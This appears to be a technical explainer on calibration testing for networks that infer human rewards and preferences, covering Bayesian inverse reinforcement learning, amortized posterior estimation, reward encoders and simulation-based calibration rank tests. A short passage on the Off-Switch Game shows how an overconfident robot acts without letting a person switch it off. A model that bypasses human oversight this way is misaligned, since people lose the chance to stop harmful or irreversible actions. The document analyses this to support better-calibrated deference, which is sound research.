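# Calibration checks for neural networks that infer human objectives

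## Inferring what a person wants as a statistical problem

A neural network can learn to turn a record of what someone did, such as the routes they drove or the answers they preferred, into a probability distribution over what that person wants. A calibration check tests whether those probabilities are right. For example, intervals that carry a 90% probability should contain the truth about nine times in ten. Testing this requires knowing the person's true objectives. Nobody can look these up for a real person, so testers often use simulated people whose objectives they set themselves.

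Inferring an agent's objective from its actions is known more widely as inverse reinforcement learning. The objective is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Many kinds of behaviour carry information about it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, include demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two options, a push that corrects a robot's arm, and switching the robot off. Below, x stands for behaviour of any kind, and θ for the objective parameter, the unknown numbers that describe what the person wants, such as the weights a driver puts on speed and comfort or the value a diner puts on each item of a menu.

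### Bayes' rule for objectives

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate θ after an observer has seen the behaviour x:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(x)

The prior, p(θ), is the distribution over objective parameters θ that the analyst assumes before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability that a person with objective θ would produce the behaviour x. Multiplying the two, and dividing by p(x) so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, p(θ | x). The posterior assigns more probability than the prior to objectives that would have made the behaviour likely, and less to the others.

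In their practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain the rule with the example of a thrown ball. θ is the angle of the throw, and x is the distance the ball travels, which also depends on a random tailwind. A ball that landed 13 metres away was probably thrown at either a low or a high angle, with angles in between unlikely, so the posterior has two peaks. Averaging them would give one of those unlikely angles. A posterior over objectives can also have two peaks. A driver who avoids the motorway may dislike speed or tolls, and a compromise between the two explanations could be worse than either.

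In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to reward functions and pointed out that the choice of prior depends on the task. An analyst who knows nothing may use a uniform prior over a range of rewards. If most situations hardly matter to the person, a prior concentrated near zero fits better. For a task with a goal, they suggested a prior that allows a few high rewards among many low ones. Each of these priors is an assumption about people that can be wrong.

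A 90% credible interval summarizes the posterior as a range of θ that holds 90% of the posterior probability. When θ consists of several numbers, the range becomes a region. Many different regions hold 90%, so *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) uses the smallest one, called the highest posterior density region.

### A formula for how people choose

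The likelihood requires a model of how wants turn into actions. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β is the choice sensitivity. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose a traveller can choose a window seat, which they value at 1, or an aisle seat, which they value at 0. The probability that they choose the window is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), which is 50% for β = 0, 73% for β = 1 and 95% for β = 3.

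An observer who does not know which seat the traveller likes gives equal prior probability to the window being worth 1 more than the aisle and to it being worth 1 less. The traveller then takes the window. If the observer assumes β = 1, the posterior probability that the traveller prefers the window is 73%, and a second window choice raises it to 88%. A second observer, who has the same prior and sees the same first choice but assumes β = 3, reaches 95% after that choice.

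For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the value in the formula is usually the total future reward that an action leads to, assuming the person acts as well as possible afterwards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the model in this form. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the model as standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that tunes language models on people's comparisons of outputs, with β usually a single fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

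Jeon and colleagues derived this formula as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for a person who settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. Other accounts of noisy choice are also plausible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that market researchers widely use random-utility models, in which a person's valuations vary from occasion to occasion and the person takes whichever option they value most at that moment.

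### Why one answer is not enough

Even a correct choice model does not fully determine the objective. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. The problem has been known since the field began, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treats it as the key issue, which it calls degeneracy. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, in which the expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three states. High reward at any one of those three would explain the behaviour.

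The Boltzmann formula is part of the trouble, because adding the same constant to every option's value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The constant cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. Doubling all values and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. An added constant is harmless for a choice between seats, but it can matter a great deal for a task that ends when the person succeeds. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that two rewards that differ by a constant can produce identical preferences between pieces of behaviour but have different optimal behaviour. Suppose one reward function subtracts a point for each step in a maze and another adds a point for each step. A person who compares stretches of equal length would give the same answers under both, but the best plan is to leave the maze as fast as possible under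 the first and never to leave under the second.

More data of the same kind will not settle such cases. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised the ambiguity that remains with unlimited data, for both demonstrations and comparisons. How much harm this ambiguity does depends on how the inferred reward is used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that complete knowledge of a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One moves reward between earlier and later moments while preserving the order of the totals, and the other moves it between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. Neither changes which plans are better in the environment where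 the person acted. The guarantee fails in an environment that responds even slightly differently to actions, or for a person who weighs the future even slightly differently.

Real data sets are also finite, which adds ordinary statistical uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues cite both problems as reasons to want a whole posterior instead of a single best estimate. A single estimate picks one of the rewards that fit the data and omits that others fit too.

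### Simulated people and amortized inference

Computing the posterior exactly is rarely possible. Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples possible rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. It is accurate if it runs long enough, but it must compute how an expert would behave under one candidate reward after another, and start again for every new person.

Amortized inference does most of that computation once, in advance. The analyst trains a network, which then turns any new record of behaviour into an approximate posterior in a single quick pass. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) explain in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* that the word "amortized" comes from accounting, because the initial effort of training is spread over many uses. They estimate that the trained network is several orders of magnitude faster than Markov chain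 Monte Carlo.

Studies of computer users give an idea of the computing time involved. Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023) studied typing, menu selection and pointing in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, and report that traditional fitting can take hours or even days per user. In *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (2023), training took between three and nine hours on a laptop, after which the system needed four observations of a user and a few milliseconds. The unknowns in this kind of work include physical and mental traits as well as wishes, but the procedure is the same.

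The training examples come from a simulated person, or human model, which is a program that takes an objective parameter θ and produces behaviour or feedback x. The analyst draws a θ from the prior, runs the program, stores the pair of θ and x, and repeats this thousands of times. The network then learns which objectives tend to go with which behaviour. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), who present a software library for this purpose in *BayesFlow 2*, stress that nobody needs to write down the likelihood as a formula as long as the program runs. Training a network on such pairs to output the posterior directly is called neural posterior estimation.

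Other networks learn from real behaviour and need no simulated people, because their training objective includes a formula for how people choose. The method of Bajgar and colleagues, for example, uses the Boltzmann model in its loss. Such methods still rely on an assumption about people, but it is in the training objective rather than in a simulation.

### Two ways to be wrong

Approximation error is the gap between the network's posterior and the exact posterior for the same simulated person. It can arise because the network is too small, was trained on too few examples, or cannot represent a posterior with two peaks. More simulations or a better network design can reduce it, and an analyst can measure it without data from real people.

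Misspecification is a difference between the simulated person or the prior and the real people under study. It can make the answer wrong even when the computation is exact. For example, if real travellers have β = 1 but the simulated traveller has β = 3, an exact calculation after one window choice gives a 95% probability that the traveller prefers the window. Only 73% of real travellers who choose the window actually prefer it.

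Skalse and Abate argue that some misspecification is unavoidable, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would amount to solving much of psychology. For example, standard models commonly assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but many experiments contradict these assumptions.

Deistler and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for data that the simulator could not have produced under any parameter setting. That definition suits many scientific instruments, but it doesn't cover the traveller's case. If half of all travellers prefer each seat, simulated and real travellers both choose the window half the time, so a single choice never looks unusual.

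A wrong human model can also cause approximation error that no test on simulated people would show. Kühmichel and colleagues contrast the network with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which, once it has converged, returns the posterior that follows from the assumed model, even if that model is poor. A trained network has no such guarantee when real behaviour falls outside its training data. Its output may then match neither the real person nor the posterior that follows from the analyst's assumptions.

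### Calibration, and the cost of overconfidence

A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that its 90% intervals contain the true θ in 90% of cases, its 50% intervals in 50%, and so on for every level. The coverage of an interval or region is the share of cases in which it contains the truth. To estimate coverage, a tester collects many pairs of a known θ and the corresponding behaviour x, computes the method's interval for each x, and counts how often the interval contains θ. Hermans and colleagues call a method conservative if its coverage is at least the stated level. A method with lower coverage is overconfident.

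This definition averages over cases, so a network can be overconfident about some people and underconfident about others and still be calibrated overall. A network that ignores the behaviour and always returns the prior is also perfectly calibrated if the prior is right, although it is useless for inferring what a particular person wants. The average also depends on where the cases come from. A count over pairs from the simulated person can reveal approximation error but not misspecification. Detecting misspecification would require pairs from real people, with some independent measurement of what they want.

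The width of the posterior matters when a system acting on its estimate can ask questions, wait, or let somebody stop it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system that must fix its behaviour now and will learn nothing more does best by planning for the average reward under the posterior. Two posteriors with the same average then lead to the same plan, even if one is wider.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest case. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot is built to maximise the person's benefit but has only a probability distribution for U. If the person is fully rational, waiting is never worse than acting, because the person blocks the action exactly when U is negative.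 But the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the robot's distribution narrows.

If U is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, waiting is worth 0.083 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the advantage is only 0.004. If the person presses the wrong button 2% of the time, waiting is still better by about 0.06 at a standard deviation of 1, but at 0.5 acting without asking is better by about 0.016. So if the calibrated standard deviation is 1 and the robot's network returns 0.5, the robot acts when it should have let the person decide, even though its mean is correct and only its standard deviation is wrong.

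*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) observes that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that is very unsure of what the person wants will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful. Deferring can also be the wrong choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler on board, which should not offer the child an off switch. Still, deferring unnecessarily is usually the less serious mistake, because an unnecessary question takes time, while an action that a person would have stopped may be impossible to undo. Hermans and colleagues make a similar judgment about science, where they consider excluding a plausible value much worse than keeping an implausible one.

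### An example with one number

One case is small enough to solve by hand. Let θ be a single number, say how much a person prefers quiet roads to fast ones, on a scale where the population has mean 0 and variance 1. The prior is then the standard normal distribution, N(0,1). Let x be a summary of the person's route choices:

x = sθ + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25

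The number s measures how strongly behaviour responds to preference, much like β in the Boltzmann model. When s is near zero, the choices give almost no information about what the person wants. The simulated person has s = 1.

When the prior and the observation noise are both normal, the posterior is also normal, and its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the observation. The prior has precision 1 and the observation has precision 1/0.25 = 4, so the posterior has precision 5 and variance 1/5 = 0.2. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean, 0, and the observation, x, weighted by their precisions: (1 × 0 + 4 × x)/5 = 0.8x. For a person whose summary is x = 1.5, the posterior has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.45, and the 90% credible interval runs from 0.46 to 1.94. A network trained on this simulated person, with no approximation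 error, would return exactly this posterior.

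## How networks are trained to infer rewards and preferences

Researchers use "amortized" for networks that save different amounts of computation. Some networks take any new person's behaviour as input and return a posterior at once. Others represent the posterior for a single data set and must be retrained for each new person. This matters for calibration because most checks need hundreds or thousands of people whose objectives the tester knows, and the computation required for each person limits how many the tester can include.

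### Training on simulated people

Neural posterior estimation works from stored pairs of θ and x. The network reads x and returns a distribution q(θ | x), and training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = average over pairs of −log q(θ | x)

The loss is low when q gives a high probability density to the θ that really produced x. No step requires the exact posterior, yet the loss is lowest when q equals it, as Radev, Mertens and colleagues (2020) show in *BayesFlow*. To see why, consider all the pairs that share one particular x. Their θ values follow the exact posterior p(θ | x), because the program drew each θ from the prior and then x from the likelihood. The average loss over these pairs splits into two parts:

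average of −log q(θ | x) = H + KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x))

H is the entropy of the exact posterior, which does not depend on the network. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. The loss therefore reaches its minimum when q equals the exact posterior for every x that the simulated person can produce.

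The argument requires unlimited training pairs and a network flexible enough to represent the posterior. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) gives the same conditions for strictly proper scoring rules, a wider family of losses that are minimised on average only by the true distribution. Real training doesn't fully meet either condition, so the network's posterior differs from the true one, and this difference is called approximation error.

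In the one-number example at the end of the previous section, suppose the network can return only normal distributions with mean ax and variance v, so that training has to find only a and v. The average squared distance between θ and ax is (1 − a)² + 0.25a², which is smallest at a = 0.8, where it equals 0.2. With this a, the average loss is ½ log(2πv) + 0.2/(2v), which is smallest at v = 0.2. Both values match the exact posterior. Halving the standard deviation from its best value raises the average loss by 0.81, while doubling it raises the loss by only 0.32. The loss therefore penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same proportion.

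Moon and colleagues applied the method to computer users, with three or four unknown traits per task. *Supplementary Material for “Amortized Inference with User Simulations”* describes the networks in detail. The simulated user is a small network trained with reinforcement learning to do the task. It takes the traits θ and the state of the task as inputs, so one network can act as a user with any combination of traits.

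One of the inference network's two parts is an encoder, or summary network, which compresses a user's behaviour into a fixed number of features because users complete different numbers of trials. For pointing, the encoder first turns each trial, including the path of the cursor, into 32 numbers. It also has four learned vectors of 32 numbers each. For each vector, it scores every trial and forms a weighted sum of the trials, giving more weight to those with higher scores. This produces four new vectors however many trials the user completed, and the order of the trials doesn't affect the result. After another round of the same operations, the encoder averages the four vectors into one list of 32 features.

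The second part, an invertible network, turns random numbers into draws of θ. It starts from standard normal noise and changes it in five steps. Each step splits the numbers into two halves. It uses one half, together with the 32 features, to compute how far to stretch and shift the other half, and then swaps their roles. Since every stretch and shift has an exact inverse, the network also runs backwards, from a θ to the noise u that would have produced it. This gives the density that the loss needs:

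−log q(θ | x) = ½‖u‖² − log|det J| + constant

The determinant of J measures how much the backward mapping expands or shrinks the space around θ. The posterior can be skewed or, if training goes well, have two peaks, because the method doesn't force it into a bell shape. The inference network for pointing has about 118,000 parameters, far fewer than language models have.

For menu search, the R² between the true and estimated traits of simulated users ranged from 0.90 down to 0.33 across the four traits. A well-calibrated network can still have a low R², because the correct posterior for a trait that hardly affects behaviour is wide. Moon and colleagues also trained networks that returned only a single best estimate. These recovered the traits about as well, and one of the pointing traits much better (an R² of 0.65 against 0.38). Accuracy alone would not justify the invertible network, but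 unlike the single-estimate networks, it provides a measure of uncertainty whose calibration can be checked.

Neural posterior estimation is amortized only over the people that the prior and the program can generate. When Moon and colleagues trained the menu network on a prior taken from earlier literature and tested it on users drawn from a uniform prior, the R² for one trait was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for a network trained on the uniform prior. Training also has to cover the situations in which people act. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) chooses driver parameters and traffic scenarios jointly when generating training examples, because the same driver behaves differently behind different leading cars.

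Networks can be trained the same way to infer goals. Moon, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a network only on simulated users to infer which target a person intends to select in a three-dimensional scene. The network takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to help real users. Fast inference also reduces the compute needed for testing. In Kühmichel and colleagues' software, one call returns posterior draws for many people at once, and another returns the density at any chosen θ.

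Some related methods give up this advantage. Radev and colleagues describe neural methods that adapt their simulations step by step to resemble one observed data set. This takes fewer simulations, but the training applies only to that data set, so a second person's data needs a new round of training.

### Reward encoders fitted to one data set

Reward encoders learn from recorded feedback, and their training objective includes the human model as a formula. The unknown is usually a whole reward function R, which assigns a value to every action available in every situation (or state), so R replaces θ.

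The technique behind these encoders is variational inference, which picks the closest match to the posterior from a family of simpler distributions q(R). Training maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = average over R drawn from q of log p(D | R) − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R))

D is the recorded feedback. The first term of the ELBO favours rewards that make the feedback likely, and the second keeps q close to the prior. Because the ELBO and the divergence KL(q(R) ‖ p(R | D)) add up to log p(D), which does not depend on q, raising the ELBO brings q closer to the exact posterior.

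In this divergence q comes first, whereas in neural posterior estimation it comes second. The order matters when q is too simple to match the posterior. Suppose the posterior for the driver who avoids the motorway has two narrow peaks far apart, one for disliking speed and one for disliking tolls, and the network can return only one bell curve. Neural posterior estimation would produce a wide curve that spans both peaks. Maximising the ELBO would produce a narrow curve on one peak and leave out the other explanation.

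*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL, the best-known reward encoder. Its encoder takes a state and returns a mean and a variance for the reward there. Calculating how likely a demonstration was with the Boltzmann formula also requires each action's value, which is its total future reward with later rewards discounted. Computing these values for a single candidate reward can take hours in a complex environment, and a sampler would need them for thousands of candidates.

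AVRIL avoids this by training a second network, Q, alongside the encoder. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the value of action a in state s. Any set of action values implies a reward for each recorded step, namely the value of the action taken minus the discounted value of the next one, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor. The objective uses this to tie the two networks together:

objective = sum over recorded steps of log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

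P is the Boltzmann probability of the recorded action, and λ sets how strongly the action values are tied to q. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that the shortcut is theoretically questionable, because action values belong to a single reward function while q covers many.

The formula may also produce poorly calibrated uncertainty. The choice probability P depends on Q but not on R, so demonstrations affect the encoder only through the tie. At λ = 0 the encoder returns the prior. Suppose a reward has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and its implied value is also 0. For each recorded step, the terms of the objective that involve the posterior variance v sum to ½(1 − λ) log v − ½v, which is largest at v = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5 the variance is 0.5, whether the data contain ten such steps or ten thousand, and with λ at 1 or above it shrinks to zero. In this case the stated uncertainty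 depends on a tuning setting, not on the evidence. Bajgar and colleagues observed the same sensitivity in practice and found AVRIL overconfident. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds on the same objective to learn rewards for language models.

People give feedback in other ways than by demonstration. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, keep AVRIL's two networks and its tie but add a formula for each of four kinds of feedback:

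- Comparisons follow the Boltzmann formula, applied to the total rewards of two stretches of behaviour. With only two options, this is also known as the Bradley–Terry model.
- Demonstrations follow the Boltzmann formula too, but applied to the action values at each step.
- Ratings depend on a noisy impression of the total reward and a set of cutpoints between the grades. With three grades, cutpoints at −1 and 1 and a total reward of 0, the formula gives the lowest grade a probability of 27%, the middle one 46% and the highest 27%. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced.
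- Stops become more likely as mistakes build up. At each step the formula adds the value lost by not taking the best action to a running total, in which older losses can count for less. The chance of a stop at that step is 1 − exp(−c × total), where c describes how strict the supervisor is. If c is 0.5, every action loses 0.2 and old losses keep their full weight, the chance is about 10% at the first step and 39% at the fifth. A run without a stop is informative as well, since its probability is the chance that the supervisor never intervened.

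The training objective adds up the log probabilities of all the feedback. The formulas for these probabilities determine how much one comparison counts relative to one rating, so nobody has to set those weights by hand. Each formula has its own settings, such as β or c, which are assumptions about the people giving feedback.

MAVRL has an adjustable weight w on the KL term, which affects the width of the posterior. When w = 1, the target is the ordinary posterior. For any other value, the distribution that maximises the first two terms of the objective is proportional to p(R) × p(D | R)^(1/w), as if the data had been repeated 1/w times. In the example with one number, w = 0.5 would double the precision of the observation from 4 to 8 and reduce the posterior variance from 0.2 to 0.11. Baur and colleagues tune the weight by standard model selection and report stable performance over a broad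 range, but a weight that produces good policies may not produce intervals of the right width.

Bajgar and colleagues changed the order of the calculation in their method, QVIRL. They start with a distribution over the optimal action values and derive the rewards from it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average over next states s′ of max Q(s′, a′)

Computing rewards from action values takes this single step, whereas computing action values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. For each state and action, the encoder returns a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding, a list of numbers that determines how strongly that action value correlates with others. The correlations matter because choices reveal only differences between action values. If two action values each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.32,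 compared with 1.41 if they were independent.

QVIRL's loss is the negative log probability of the recorded actions plus the KL divergence between the derived reward distribution and the prior. The method approximates both the maximum in the formula above and the average of the choice probability over uncertain action values. It also takes the logarithm after this averaging, whereas the ELBO takes it before. Minimizing the loss is therefore not guaranteed to give the exact posterior, even with a perfectly flexible network. In small environments, the result was still close to the exact posterior, and Bajgar and colleagues found it well calibrated.

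AVRIL, MAVRL and QVIRL each use one network to supply the reward distribution for every state, including states that nobody demonstrated. The network takes a state as input rather than a person's behaviour, and its weights store the evidence about that person, so testing coverage over many simulated people requires a new fit for each. Bajgar and colleagues fitted QVIRL separately to each of their 100 test environments. In the small grid environments of Baur and colleagues, one fit takes between 4 and 5 seconds, so fitting a thousand simulated people would take about an hour and a quarter. In a simulated lunar landing task, one fit takes 46.5 seconds, and the same test would take about 13 hours.

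### Encoders for individual users

The usual reward model for a language model treats all raters as one person. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, it learns that the two are equally good, which describes nobody. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed an encoder that reads a set of comparisons from a single user and returns a distribution over a latent vector z, a short list of numbers that stands for that user's tastes. A second network, r(s, z), gives the reward of an item s for a user with vector z. The training objective is again an ELBO, averaged over users:

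average over z drawn from the encoder of log P(choice | z) − KL(encoder's distribution ‖ p(z))

P is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the rewards r(s, z). The method needs only one thing that ordinary reward learning does not, which is data showing which comparisons came from the same person. It is amortized over users because the trained encoder can process a new user's comparisons without further training.

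The latent vector z has no true value to check calibration against. Rotating all the latent vectors and adjusting the reward network to cancel the rotation would leave every prediction the same. With a rotationally symmetric prior, such as the standard normal, the KL term would not change either. A rank test or a coverage count on z is therefore meaningless. The encoder may also collapse and return nearly the same distribution for everyone, whatever they chose.

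Testers can check quantities that have true values, such as the difference in reward between two particular answers for a simulated user with a known reward function. They can draw many vectors from the encoder, compute the difference for each, and use the results to form an interval. They can then count how often such intervals contain the true difference. Before doing this, they have to fix a common scale for the rewards. Poddar and colleagues warn that binary choices carry little information about the scale of rewards, so learned rewards can differ widely in scale between users.

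For real users, the available check is whether predicted choices match actual ones. Among the comparisons where the network gives the first option a 70% chance, people should pick it 70% of the time. This check can't distinguish between observers who make the same predictions but differ in how sure they are of a person's preferences. The traveller from the previous section took the window seat once. An observer who assumes a choice sensitivity (β) of 1 is then 73% sure that the traveller prefers the window, and gives a 61% chance that they will take it again. An observer who is certain that the traveller prefers the window but assumes β = 0.43 also predicts 61%.

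A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can read a person's past choices from its prompt without a separate encoder. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a version simple enough to analyse. Each answer has a list of known features, and θ contains the weights a person puts on them. The prompt lists the feature differences for several pairs of answers, each with +1 or −1 for the person's choice, followed by a new pair. To estimate θ, the network multiplies each difference by its choice, averages the results and applies one learned matrix. It then uses the estimate to predict the new choice. Training minimises the prediction error over a population of people with different θ. The network is amortized over people, but it outputs a single choice probability rather than a posterior.

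Sun and colleagues proved that this network's estimates can stay wrong for some people, however many choices it is given, because the average it computes does not grow in proportion to θ. With a single feature difference of ±1, the average approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4. A multiplier that is correct for a person with θ = 1 therefore gives an estimate of 2.1 for a person with θ = 4, and predicts a choice probability of 89% when the true one is 98%. To address this, they add the time a person took to answer, which carries information about the strength of the preference.

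The paper describes the failure as a fundamental limit of binary choices, but its proof covers only networks with one layer and a linear last step. In the example, tanh(θ/2) is different for every θ, so a network that could learn the inverse curve would recover θ from enough choices. The result is a good reason to test predictions separately for people with weak and strong preferences, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall average.

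### Learning the decision maker instead of the posterior

Simulating a person can be slow because the program may have to work out a good plan for every new θ. Before neural networks were common in this work, researchers reduced the computation in other ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who chooses her route to work by the scenery she likes. An observer wants to infer her preferences from only the durations of her commutes. The paper uses approximate Bayesian computation, which tries a θ, computes the best behaviour for it, simulates some commutes and measures how far their durations are from the real ones. The share of simulations that come close enough serves as the likelihood of θ. A Gaussian process models the discrepancy and is used to choose the next θ, so that fewer simulations are needed. Inferring another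 person's preferences would require repeating the whole procedure.

A newer option is to train a network once to imitate the decision maker for any θ, then run ordinary Bayesian inference for each person with the network in place of the slow program. Moon, Do and colleagues (2022) did this for pointing and clicking in *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation*. Their simulated user takes as inputs the weights it puts on clicking successfully and finishing quickly, along with traits such as the noise in its vision. Inference for 20 participants took a few hours instead of thousands of hours. In *Likelihood approximation networks (LANs) for fast inference of simulation models*, Fengler et al. instead train a network to learn the likelihood of simulated decisions, which standard inference methods can then use. Differentiable user models similarly use a surrogate,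 but its output changes smoothly with θ, so an inference method can compute which way to adjust θ.

*Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) models tasks such as throwing an object at a target. The simulated person receives a noisy measurement m of the target's position, combines it with prior beliefs about where targets tend to be, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The cost can include effort as well as missing the target. Here θ contains the person's beliefs, the noise in their senses and movements, and their objectives, which are the parameters of the cost function.

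For most cost functions the best action has no formula, so Straub and colleagues train a network f(θ, m) to return it. They need no solved examples. For each training case, they draw possible target positions and movement errors, compute the cost of the network's action, and adjust the network to reduce that cost. Training takes 10 minutes. Straub and colleagues stress that they amortize the decision the person faces, not the inference about the person. For that inference, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method draws 20,000 posterior samples for one person with 60 trials in about 10 seconds. At this speed, a coverage test on a thousand simulated people would take just under three hours.

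With this design, approximation error comes mainly from the imitation. Even if the sampler is accurate, it draws from the posterior for the network's version of the person, and a small bias in that version matters more as data accumulate. In the example with one number, if the learned decision maker is off by 0.1 in every observation, the 90% interval still contains the truth 89% of the time after one observation. After a hundred observations, the posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.05 and its centre is two standard deviations from the truth on average, so coverage falls to about 36%. A test with few trials per simulated person would miss the problem. For cost functions with an exact solution, Straub and colleagues replaced the network with that solution and got very similar posteriors.

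The table shows which checks each design permits when the tester knows the simulated person's θ or can compute a reference posterior. For real people, testers can also compare predicted choices with actual ones under any of these designs.

| Design | Example | Amortized over | Work for a new person | Checks it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural posterior estimation | Moon and colleagues (2023) | People that the prior and simulator can generate | One pass through the network | Coverage and rank tests on thousands of simulated people; comparison with a reference posterior |
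| Reward encoder | Chan and van der Schaar; Baur and colleagues; Bajgar and colleagues | States and actions within one data set | A new fit | Coverage and rank tests with one fit per simulated person; comparison with a reference posterior in small environments |
| User encoder with a latent vector | Poddar and colleagues | Users | One pass | Predicted choices; reward differences for simulated users; no test on the latent vector |
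| Transformer that reads choices in its prompt | Sun and colleagues | People | One pass | Predicted choices only |
| Learned decision maker | Straub and colleagues | Values of θ and measurements | A new sampling run | The network's actions against exact solutions; coverage and rank tests with one sampling run per simulated person |

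## Calibration tests on simulated people

Each simulated person provides one comparison between a known θ and the network's posterior. A single comparison is very weak evidence about calibration, since even a correct 90% interval misses the true θ one time in ten. Calibration tests therefore combine results from hundreds or thousands of simulated people.

### The rank test

The rank test, also known as simulation-based calibration or SBC, relies on two equivalent ways of producing a pair of θ and x:

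p(θ) × p(x | θ) = p(x) × p(θ | x)

The left side describes the tester's procedure of drawing θ from the prior and then running the simulated person. The right side describes another procedure that produces each pair of θ and x with the same probability. It first picks a behaviour x, as often as the simulated person produces it, and then draws θ from the exact posterior for that x. Therefore, among test cases with the same x, the true θ is a draw from the exact posterior.

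Suppose the network's posterior is exact and the tester takes L draws from it. Together with the true θ, these make L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. If the tester sorts them by size, the true θ is equally likely to be in any position. Its rank, the number of posterior draws below it, therefore takes each value from 0 to L with probability 1/(L + 1). This holds for every x, so it also holds on average over all simulated people.

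Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, explains the idea as a guessing game. Someone hides the true parameter among draws from the network's posterior, and a player tries to pick it out. If the posterior is exact, no strategy beats chance. One strategy is to sort the candidates by size, and most of the other tests in use amount to sorting them differently.

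The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw θ from the prior and run the simulated person to get x.
2. Give x to the network and take L draws from its posterior.
3. Count how many draws are smaller than the true θ, breaking any ties at random.
4. Repeat this for N simulated people and plot a histogram of the N ranks.

If θ consists of several numbers, each gets its own histogram.

With 1,000 simulated people and 99 draws for each, the ranks run from 0 to 99. A histogram with 20 bars, each covering five ranks, should have about 50 people in each bar, with a standard deviation of 6.9 from chance. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), which introduced the test in its current form, adds a grey band to the plot that covers 99% of the variation expected from a uniform histogram. Here the band runs from about 33 to 69. Even an exact posterior has a roughly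 18% chance of producing at least one bar outside the band, so one such bar is weak evidence of a fault. A pattern across neighbouring bars is much stronger evidence.

The table shows the expected results for the one-number example, where the exact posterior has mean 0.8x and standard deviation 0.45. The middle column gives the average of the two central bars.

| Network's posterior | Lowest bar | Middle bars | Highest bar | Coverage of 90% intervals |
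|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Half the correct standard deviation | about 200 | 25 | about 200 | 59% |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | about 1 | 99 | about 1 | 99.9% |
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | about 125 | 44 | 16 | 86% |

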